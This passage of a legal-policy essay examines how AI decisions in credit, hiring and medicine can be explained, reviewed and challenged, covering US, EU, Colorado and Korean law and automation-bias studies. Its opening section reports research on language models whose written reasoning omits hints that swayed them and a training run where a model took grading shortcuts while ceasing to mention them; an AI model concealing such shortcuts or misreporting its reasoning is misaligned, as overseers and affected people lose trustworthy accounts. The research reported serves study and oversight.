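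The problem is harder when the language model also makes the assessment it explains, as when an employer asks it to read CVs and rank the applicants. Many current models first write out a long chain of reasoning, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether that record is faithful. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

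Both models are now old. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 newer models and examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. The hint was missing from both the reasoning and the final answer in only 11.8% of these cases. But in more than half, the reasoning mentioned the hint and the final answer did not. This share ranged from about 20% for one model to about 95% for another. A rejected job applicant would normally see only the final answer.

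The improvement since 2025 may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the studies counted mentions differently. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automated judge rated 69.7% of the models' accounts as faithful, while another method gave a figure of 82.6%. A regulator who wanted to set a minimum rate would first have to choose how to measure it.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts (tricks that earn a good grade without doing the task properly) also changed what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model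 took but didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

An employer with good intentions might train a hiring model never to mention an applicant's age in its reasoning. The model might then stop using age, or it might only stop mentioning it, and no one could tell which from the reasoning alone. The employer would learn more by changing the dates on a sample of CVs and checking whether the ranking changes.

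Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly instead of relying on the text it produces. Such a reading could help an investigator decide what to test, but a court would need evidence that it is accurate before treating it as proof of why an applicant was turned down for a job.

### Should high-stakes decisions use readable models?

Cynthia Rudin would avoid these problems by using only readable models for high-stakes decisions. One such model, in her *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, about as accurately as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defence lawyer can understand this rule without software and can ask why it treats young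 men differently from young women.

The evidence on whether readable models make more mistakes is mixed. In a 2018 contest on home-loan data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, Rudin's team found a difference of only about one percentage point between all the methods it tried, including readable ones. Bordt and colleagues found that a linear model and a more complex one performed about equally well on a diabetes dataset and agreed on 94% of their predictions. However, Pratama and Tseng report that studies of credit scoring usually find a noticeable but modest advantage for complex models over simple linear ones. Their own model, which combines five others, identified only six more defaults out of 1,422 than a random forest. Because a random forest is also hard to read, this is weak evidence about whether readable models are less accurate, but it does suggest that adding complexity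 soon brings little improvement.

If a readable model is less accurate than a complex one, some applicants are harmed too, because lenders using it refuse more people who would have repaid. A provider that wants to use a complex model should therefore have to show how much accuracy a readable one would lose on the same data. This takes little work, since a developer can train a simple model in an afternoon. Many banks may not need persuading to use readable models, since research cited in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) found that banks often choose simpler models that are accurate enough.

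Readable models don't remove every problem described here. Even with the two-factor scorecard, a lender can choose whether to name income or the address. But the choice matters much less because the applicant can ask for the whole scorecard and check the sum. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticism not to apply to readable models, though they knew of no research on how well such models work when the provider wants to mislead. Such a provider could, for example, use a scorecard with a line such as "lifestyle index: −60", where another company computes the index with a model nobody can read.

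A short table of points also can't be applied directly to a CV or an X-ray. For CVs, an employer could use a language model to extract facts such as years of experience and qualifications, then rank the applicants on those facts with a readable scorecard. The model could still make extraction errors, but an applicant could see "work experience: 2 years" and correct it. The employer would lose any other information the model might have drawn from the CV, though some of that probably should not have affected the ranking anyway.

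### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

Górski also rejects the demand for technical explanations. Lawyers ask a judge for the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not for an account of what happened in the judge's brain. Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, how they defend it. Górski argues that a bank should have to provide the justification. Górski calls a right to receive weights and formulas a "regulatory fiction" because they give consumers nothing to act on. The bank also can't simply point to its model, just as a Polish court can't justify a judgment merely by citing an expert witness's conclusion.

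Checking an explanation against the law works well where the law fixes who should get what. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tested this on CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme. They used a language model to translate the programme's rules into formal logic, took 50 disputed decisions from a public register of appeals, and had software check whether each official explanation was consistent with the rules. For example, a letter might refuse help because a household earns $2,400 a month when the limit for its size is $2,900, which would seem reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the limit. The software found violations in explanations that looked reasonable and complete, and could identify the rule concerned. A failed check means that the explanation doesn't justify the decision, although the decision may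 still be right for some other reason.

This check doesn't require anybody to know how the agency reached its decision, which is a great advantage when the model is opaque. But no statute sets out who deserves a private loan. The bank sets most of the standard itself, so it can usually find a justification that fits. Suppose its model marks down everyone from one neighbourhood, and the bank justifies each refusal by citing the applicant's debts. Every refused applicant does have debts, and debts are a lawful ground for refusal, but none of the bank's letters mentions that the neighbourhood made the difference. An investigator would discover this only by finding people from elsewhere who had the same debts and got the loan.

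Current law also leaves limited room for replacing explanation with justification, because a justification that ignored what the model did would fail under both Regulation B and the GDPR, however well the bank argued it. Górski is more convincing on what an explanation should include besides an account of what the model did. Our applicant learns more from "your repayments would exceed 40% of your income, which is our limit" than from a Shapley value of −8. If the bank applied that limit to everyone, the justification would also be faithful, because the bank would in effect be using a readable rule.

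### Human reasons are often unfaithful too

Górski adds that judges' published reasons may differ from the intuitions and biases that influenced their decisions. He offers no experiments, but psychologists have done many. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. When the researchers asked why, shoppers talked about quality, and nobody mentioned position. The hint tests on language models have a similar design and result.

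A law that demanded perfect faithfulness from machines would hold them to a standard that loan officers have never met, which is a good reason not to ban a model merely because its explanations are imperfect. It is a weak argument for accepting unfaithful explanations, though, because the law has never simply trusted human ones either. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer, and a court can compare the officer's stated reason with how the officer treated other applicants. One officer's odd habits also affect only a few hundred people, while a bank may apply the same model to every application it receives.

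Unlike a human decision, a model's decision can be repeated exactly. An investigator can run our applicant's file a second time with only the postcode changed, but a loan officer would remember the first file. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with this kind of access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. The applicant has no such access and must usually rely on the letter alone.

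## What does the law do when no faithful explanation can be given?

Suppose our loan applicant asks why the model returned 540, and the bank truthfully answers that nobody knows. Lawmakers and courts have dealt with this in three ways. Some forbid the bank to use a model it can't explain. Others require only as much explanation as the technology allows, which leaves the applicant with an unexplained refusal. Still others let the bank use the model but make it prove it did nothing wrong if someone sues.

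### Forbidding models that nobody can explain

In Circular 2022-03, issued on 26 May 2022, the CFPB held that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender can't defend itself by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", and it may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that lenders may rely on post-hoc explanations only if they can validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

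The circular itself deserves little weight. A circular only states how an agency reads the law, and in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which no such notice can repeal. Regulation B has no exception for complex models. The closest thing is its excuse for inadvertent errors, which are mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen even though the lender has reasonable procedures to avoid them. A lender could use this excuse if a software fault attached the wrong letter to a file, but would struggle to use it for a model it chose knowing that nobody could interpret it.

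In practice, few lenders will have to admit that they have no reasons. Software that computes Shapley values returns a ranked list of factors for any model, however opaque, and the lender can copy the top four into a letter. Unless someone checks whether those reasons are accurate, the ban affects only lenders that don't have such software.

Colorado's draft rules of August 2026 would extend the same idea to hiring, housing, insurance and other fields. Under the draft by the Colorado Department of Law, a deployer breaks the law if it can't explain how the tool materially influenced the decision or how it used the person's data, or if it can't accurately explain the principal reasons for the tool's influence on an adverse outcome. According to Staney, the rules are not yet final, so the adopted text may differ. The draft adds a lot to the statute, because an employer can easily describe the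 tool's role ("software ranked you 310th and we read the top 50") without knowing why the applicant came 310th.

The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers won't be able to use a tool in Colorado if its vendor can't produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. It sensibly advises them to take one recent rejection and try to write the letter that the draft would require, which takes an afternoon. If they get stuck, they should talk to the vendor or stop using the tool.

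The draft put nearly all of this risk on the deployer. It said that a developer "should" give instructions, "as appropriate", for finding the main factors behind an output. It excused the deployer from passing on some details, such as the sources of the personal data, if the developer failed to supply them, but it did not excuse missing reasons. Many hiring tools are built on another company's language model. The vendor then has to obtain that company's documentation and hand it on, but general documentation about a language model won't explain why the tool ranked one CV below another. Employers will need contracts that require vendors to supply reasons, but a small employer has little power to demand such a contract from a large vendor.

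An employer that doesn't know the reasons for its decision is in breach, but the trade secret exception may protect one that knows them and keeps them secret. This gives employers that don't know the reasons an incentive to claim a trade secret, and a rejected applicant can't tell whether the claim is true. EPIC warned in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers go on avoiding responsibility, and this loophole looks like one way to do it. The Attorney General could close it by asking any company that claims a trade secret to show the reasons to the office in confidence.

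Since lenders can rely on their federal notices for the reasons, the new ban would matter most outside lending.

Businesses complain about the cost of compliance. In its September comments, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the lenders' association AFSA reported that one member expected compliance for employment decisions alone to take four to six months and cost more than $200,000, for 10 to 15 covered decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. But the estimate covers compliance as a whole, including human review, and a company with so few decisions could also have a manager make them without the tool.

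Crenshaw asked Colorado to exempt tools that only apply criteria set by people in advance, such as a minimum score. This would usefully encourage companies to choose rules that everyone can read. But companies can still apply a readable rule to wrong data, and applicants would lose Colorado's correction and review rights for exempt tools. It would be better to keep these tools covered and make their disclosure very short.

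### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The EU's Court of Justice came close to a ban in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on passenger name records. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state, which looks for terrorists and serious criminals. Software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria, such as a suspicious combination of route and payment method. An official must review every match individually before the authorities act on it. This review is necessary because at least five out of six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches.

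The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It also objected to the opacity of such systems. If nobody can understand why the program flagged a passenger, an official cannot properly review the match, and the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy, in particular the chance to argue that the result was discriminatory.

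The Court did not require the authorities to publish their criteria. Publishing them would have helped smugglers. But a passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and the program. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security prevents it. An authority can meet these requirements only if it has criteria that a judge can read.

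The Court was interpreting a directive that requires criteria fixed in advance, so the judgment is not a general ban on opaque AI in government. Many other laws have no such wording. An authority could also argue that the ban doesn't cover a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because that model doesn't change its own criteria. But the Court's concern about remedies applies just as much to a frozen model, because freezing it doesn't make it easier for a judge to understand. The right to an effective remedy is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so people can invoke it wherever an authority applies EU law.

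### What would a ban cost applicants?

The best argument against a ban is that it would also harm applicants. AFSA gives the example of lenders that analyse the money going in and out of a bank account to offer a first credit card to people with little credit history. It warns that heavy duties would make lenders retreat from this kind of automation. Suppose a readable scorecard approves 300 out of 1,000 such people, and a complex model could approve another 100 with no additional defaults. Banning the complex model would deny credit to 100 people who would have repaid it.

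This is a drawback, but a lender may be able to avoid much of it by using the scorecard for everyone and then letting the complex model approve some of the people the scorecard rejects. The complex model would never turn down anyone who had passed the scorecard, and each of the 600 people still refused could learn which points they lacked. Regulation B may not allow this, however. When an officer reviews a borderline score, the letter has to draw on both the score and the review, and a regulator might likewise require reasons from both models. The CFPB could settle the question by adding a paragraph to its commentary.

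In lending, complex models usually have a modest advantage over readable ones. The advantage may be much larger for reading X-rays or recognising rare diseases, and a general ban on complex models would then cause deaths. A ban is easiest to defend where readable models do nearly as well and the decision takes something important from a person.

### Explaining as far as technically feasible

South Korea has chosen a much weaker duty. Under Article 3 of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result, as far as is "technically and reasonably possible". The corresponding duty in Article 34 applies to businesses that develop high-impact AI, such as systems for hiring or screening loan applications, or that offer products and services based on it.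 These businesses must draw up and carry out a plan to explain, "to the extent technically feasible", the final result, the main criteria used to reach it, and an overview of the training data.

A business can therefore comply by having a plan and following it, even if a particular applicant never receives a useful answer. The science ministry may set out the details of the duty, but it can only recommend that businesses follow them. A decree under the Act requires businesses to publish the main points of their explanation plans, except for trade secrets. The ministry can investigate and order a business to correct a violation, and a business that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has said it won't impose fines for at least the first year.

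Since March 2024, another Korean law, the Personal Information Protection Act, has given people a stronger right to request an explanation of fully automated decisions about them. The weaker clause therefore matters most when a human takes part in the decision.

The Act leaves open whether "technically feasible" means feasible for the model that the business actually uses or feasible for the task. On the first reading, a bank that replaces a scorecard with a neural network also reduces its duty to explain, because less explanation is feasible with a more opaque model. On the second, the bank would have to explain its credit decisions as well as a lender with a good readable model could, which is almost as strict as the American rule. The wording fits the first reading better, since it refers to explaining the result that the AI produced, and businesses will prefer that reading.

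There is a good argument for softening the duty to explain anyway. If the law demands explanations that nobody can give, people will invent them. A bank that faces a penalty for giving no reasons will send whatever its software produces. An applicant who reads "we can't say which factors decided your score" at least knows that the bank has no explanation. A patient may also not care how an opaque program found their tumour if it found it early.

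The argument supports honesty about what a company doesn't know, but it doesn't show that the applicant should bear the consequences. The bank chose the model, profits from it and could have bought another, while the applicant had no part in any of this. A better clause would excuse the company only if it told the person plainly that part of the explanation is missing and showed that no readable model could do the job nearly as well. Many medical device makers could probably meet the second condition, but many lenders couldn't.

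### Making the company prove its case

European equality law dealt with an opaque scoring system, operated by hand, long before machine learning became common. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in a wage group the same basic wage and added individual supplements for flexibility, training and seniority. Employees saw only the total, not how much they had received for each criterion, so they couldn't compare themselves with anyone else. Their union examined the pay of 157 employees and found that the men earned on average 6.85% more than the women.

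In its judgment of 17 October 1989 (C-109/88), the Court of Justice held that an employer must prove that it doesn't discriminate if its pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows, for a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less than men on average. The Court reasoned that without this rule, women would have no effective way to enforce equal pay, because the employer had all the information they needed. It also recognised that the rule would force employers to make their pay systems transparent, since they would have to show how they applied their criteria to defend themselves.

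The Court then assessed each criterion. An employer may reward adaptability to varying hours and places of work only if it shows that this matters for the employee's specific duties. If "flexibility" covers the quality of someone's work and women systematically receive less for it, the employer must have misapplied the criterion, since it is inconceivable that women's work is generally worse. The employer can reward seniority without special justification. Danfoss could name its criteria and argue about each of them, which an employer whose neural network ranks CVs may be unable to do.

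EU directives later extended the shift in the burden of proof to hiring and to discrimination on other grounds, such as ethnic origin or age. The person who complains must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. Take the employer with 500 applications, and suppose half come from women. If the tool's top 50 contains 35 men and 15 women, 14% of the men reach the recruiter but only 6% of the women. An applicant who could show these figures, and show that nobody can explain the ranking, would have a strong case for shifting the burden of proof to the employer.

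But the applicant doesn't have these figures. The union at Danfoss could collect pay data because its members worked there, whereas the 450 applicants whose applications went unread have never met one another. Galina Meister had the same problem in a case the Court decided on 19 April 2012 (C-415/10). Meister, an engineer of Russian origin born in 1961, applied to a German company seeking an experienced software developer. The company rejected her without an interview, readvertised the job, and rejected her again. It never gave a reason or said whether it had hired someone else. She suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin.

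The Court held that EU law gave Meister no right to learn whether the company had hired another applicant. However, a court may count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one fact suggesting discrimination. It can also consider whether the applicant's qualifications plainly matched the advertisement and whether the employer failed to invite her to an interview. This offers applicants limited help because the refusal is only one factor. After the case returned to Germany, the Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim in 2013.

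An employer that says it can't get an explanation from its software could argue that *Meister* doesn't apply because, unlike an employer that stays silent, it isn't hiding anything. A court should be slow to accept this, because the employer chose a tool that would leave it without an answer, and the applicant is as helpless as if the employer had stayed silent.

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to implement by 7 June 2026, goes further than either judgment. An employer that has not met its pay transparency duties must prove that it didn't discriminate, even if the worker hasn't established facts that suggest discrimination. The only exception is for breaches that are manifestly unintentional and minor. The AI Act has no comparable rule. Legislators could add one requiring employers that fail to explain an AI-assisted rejection to prove that it wasn't discriminatory.

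### Physical harm, but not lost jobs or loans

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) shifts the burden of proof for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. A person who claims compensation normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but the directive relaxes this requirement in several steps.

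Suppose an AI medical device reads a patient's scan and misses a tumour. The patient first has to make the claim plausible, for instance with a statement from a radiologist who can clearly see the tumour on the same scan. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, and can protect trade secrets in the process. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the device was defective.

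Even if the manufacturer discloses everything, the experts may be unable to say why the model missed the tumour. The directive's second presumption covers such cases. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. According to the preamble, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its characteristics make the proof so hard. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, so the manufacturer might show, for example, that the device misses no more tumours than a good device would.

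Article 86 of the AI Act usually gives such a patient no right to an explanation, but a patient injured by the device can now win a claim without one.

A refused borrower or rejected job applicant gains almost nothing from the Product Liability Directive. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. Under its preamble, pure economic loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. A borrower who becomes clinically depressed after a refusal might try to claim for psychological harm, but would have to show that the scoring software lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect. Few courts are likely to treat a wrong credit score as a safety defect. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made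 fault and causation easier to prove for a wider range of harms, including discrimination, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

The GDPR fills part of this gap. A company must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation, and it must pay for any harm a violation causes, including financial loss, unless it proves that it was not at fault. But the borrower must still prove that the violation caused the loss. If a bank used someone else's debt in its decision, the borrower would have to show that the bank would otherwise have granted the loan. That is easy with a scorecard, but with an opaque model someone has to rerun the application without the debt. Only the bank or its provider can do this, so it would be sensible to presume that the violation caused the loss until they have done it.

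Companies object that presumptions make them pay for harm they didn't cause. This will sometimes happen, but someone has to lose when nobody can establish the facts, and the company can usually do more to prevent that situation. It can keep records, preserve old versions of its model and choose a model that is easier to interpret. The presumptions also apply only when there is some evidence against the company, so a claimant can never win on an unexplained refusal alone.

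A more serious weakness is that the burden of proof matters only to people who go to court. Suppose a bank earns €2 million a year more with an opaque model than with a readable one, and the opaque model wrongly refuses 500 people a year. If 20 of them sue and each wins €20,000, the bank pays €400,000 and keeps the model. It would lose money on the model only if more than 100 people sued successfully every year. Injured patients often have losses large enough to justify a lawsuit, and a union can sue over the pay of a whole workforce, but someone refused an €8,000 loan will rarely find a lawyer to take the case.

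## What must the human who uses or reviews an AI output do, and does it protect people?

Even if nobody can explain why a model scored our loan applicant at 540, a person can read the applicant's bank statements and form a view. Many laws rely on this. Some put duties on the loan officer who sees the score before refusing the loan, and others give the applicant a reviewer who reexamines the case afterwards. Neither person protects the applicant if they simply accept the score.

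### Human oversight in the AI Act and the GDPR

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In our example, the software company would have to enable the loan officer to understand what the model can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the score correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The company can build some safeguards into the software and leave others for the bank to carry out. Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that the officer be able to "remain aware" of it.

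Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article doesn't mention time, though a regulator could treat time as part of support. An officer who handles 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

A reviewer who knows about a bias may still fail to resist it. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the Act in 2025 for treating automation bias as mainly the provider's concern, although the deployer's working conditions can cause it too. For example, a provider can display a warning, but it can't stop the bank from setting a quota of 200 files.

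The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people from biometric data, such as a face on a security camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. The Act does not require this check for loan and job applicants. For them, Articles 14 and 26 apply only from December 2027, with the same exemption for older systems that weakens Article 86.

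The GDPR already gives people a right to human intervention in solely automated decisions based on a contract or consent. Under the European authorities' guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. These additions are valuable because the person may know something that the model never received, such as a new job that starts next month.

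### Colorado's definition, element by element

Colorado has the most detailed definition. In the statute that the Colorado General Assembly passed, meaningful human review means review by someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also meet four conditions:

- They consider the relevant primary evidence that is available. The statute doesn't define primary evidence, but for a loan it would presumably include the bank statements and not just the software's summary of them.
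- They have training in how to conduct the review.
- They do not "default to the system output". They may agree with the tool, but only after assessing the case themselves.
- They have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it, and the principal factors that produced it. The company need not reveal source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

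The last condition raises the problem of explanation again. If nobody knows the principal factors behind the score of 540, no review of the refusal can meet the definition, however carefully the reviewer reads the bank statements. The condition that the reviewer must not default to the score will probably be the hardest to enforce, because a reviewer who upholds 98 of 100 refusals may have deferred to the score or found that it was nearly always right.

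The applicant has a right to this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The Colorado Department of Law's August draft listed seven factors for judging this, including the harm to the person, whether the company can reverse the decision, the cost of the review and the company's size. Under the draft, the company had to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. A review was presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic need, such as housing.

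The draft also described two kinds of review. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a lease because its tool counted rental violations that the tenant had been cleared of. Checking the software would not help, because it has no record that the tenant was cleared, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence. In the other example, a shop refuses someone a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer may stop after confirming that the tool worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold.

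The second example seems to conflict with the statute, which requires reviewers to consider primary evidence. If the credit score was low because of the debt of someone with the same name, this reviewer would uphold the refusal without noticing the mistake. The shopper could still have the record corrected and ask for a new decision, but would have to find the mistake first.

Several of the draft's rules protected the reviewer's independence. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the outcome, and the company had to shield the reviewer from retaliation. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the company 45 days to finish a review and prohibit AI assistance. The ban is sensible for a second AI recommendation, which would only give the reviewer another opinion to defer to, but it seems too broad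 if it also stops a reviewer from using software to find a missing page in a long file.

An employer that rejects a job applicant may fill the post before the 45 days are over. The August draft required companies to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". Thornhill's comment, published by Contestability, also asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

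The statute requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to override the decision. Its definition also covers the primary evidence and the information about the output, and it bans defaulting to that output. Crenshaw leaves out this second half of the definition when objecting that the October draft was too prescriptive because the statute requires only training and authority.

### What doctors owe their patients

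Doctors had a duty to exercise their own judgement long before AI laws existed. A doctor who injures a patient is generally liable if they failed to meet the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done. Using AI does not change this test. In a 2019 *JAMA* article on American doctors, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that a doctor who departs from usual care because an AI system recommended it risks liability if the patient is harmed, while one who follows usual care and ignores good advice from the AI generally does not.

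Doctors therefore have a legal reason to follow AI mainly when it confirms what they would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange recommendations but harms those whom such a recommendation would have saved. If using a particular tool becomes part of usual care, the legal risk will shift to doctors who ignore it.

Doctors must also obtain informed consent, which requires them to tell the patient about the important risks and benefits of a treatment and the alternatives to it. Cohen concluded in 2020 that American courts would probably not hold a doctor liable merely for failing to mention that AI had helped form a recommendation. A surgeon can explain an operation without explaining the AI model. But if the surgeon prefers the operation only because the software recommended it, the patient would surely want to know this, and how often the software is wrong.

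Some laws reserve particular decisions for clinicians. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the matter can decide that, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A Colorado law on AI in health insurance coverage decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

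Such laws protect patients only if the clinician reviews each case properly. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. A doctor can't consider a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, so a review like this would fail SB 1120. But the patient receives only a letter and can't tell how long the doctor took.

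### Can a doctor use a tool that nobody can explain?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a tool works than about how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain. Medicine has also produced many convincing theories about treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than explanation, and that regulators should require evidence that a tool is accurate for a specific use.

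This argument is strong, but testing a drug differs from testing a prediction. A drug trial shows what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas developers often test a model only on old records, which show what happened under the care patients received at the time. In a project from the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals had given those patients intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them.

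London can correctly reply that the models had passed the wrong test, and that a trial of what happens when hospitals follow the advice would have exposed the danger. But the researchers found the danger without a trial, because one of their models consisted of readable rules. They then avoided the more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same pattern without anyone being able to see it.

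A model's accuracy can also change from one hospital to the next. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It performed considerably worse than its developer had reported. No explanation of a single alert would have revealed this, so it too is a reason for better testing rather than for explanations.

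A doctor can probably meet the standard of care with an unexplained tool if someone has tested it on similar patients and measured what happened to them. The doctor should also know what information the tool receives, because that is often enough to know when to distrust it. If the tool doesn't receive a patient's list of medicines and the patient takes an unusual one, the doctor has a good reason to double-check its output.

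London's argument is weaker for loans and jobs. A biopsy can show whether a tumour was there, but nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### What happens when the AI is wrong?

These laws rely on the human to catch the tool's errors, whether or not anyone can explain the tool. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians catch such errors in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with advice from an ordinary model, and some with advice from a deliberately biased one. For example, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians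 also received explanations, which were heat maps marking the parts of the chest X-ray behind the advice.

| What the clinicians saw | Effect on diagnostic accuracy (73.0% without AI) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased advice was almost four times the benefit from the ordinary advice. Explanations recovered about two points of the loss, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though the heat maps often marked areas with little bearing on the disease. The clinicians were assessing written cases and might have been more careful with real patients, but they also did not face the interruptions of a hospital ward.

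Experience only partly helps reviewers avoid being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right in 82% of cases when the suggestion was correct and in 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Training does not eliminate automation bias either. In 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, but it weakens the case for a law that relies on people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

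Experiments on hiring have found similar effects. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races with equally good CVs. Participants chose all groups at about the same rate when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant.

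Those participants were not professional recruiters, but a 2025 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring and lending decisions. They were just as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their choices showed less gender bias when the AI was fair, so fixing the tool helped more than having people supervise it.

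People may defer to human advice as readily as to a machine's. In experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, Dutch participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. Replacing the score with a colleague's recommendation would therefore not protect an applicant better, because the reviewer would be no more independent.

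### Green's critique of oversight laws

In a 2022 article, the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require humans to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies have two flaws. First, they expect people to judge how good an algorithm's advice is, which people can't do reliably, and explanations have generally not made them better at it. Second, the policies do harm by making bad algorithms seem acceptable. The agency and the vendor can both answer any criticism of a tool by pointing out that an official makes the final decision.

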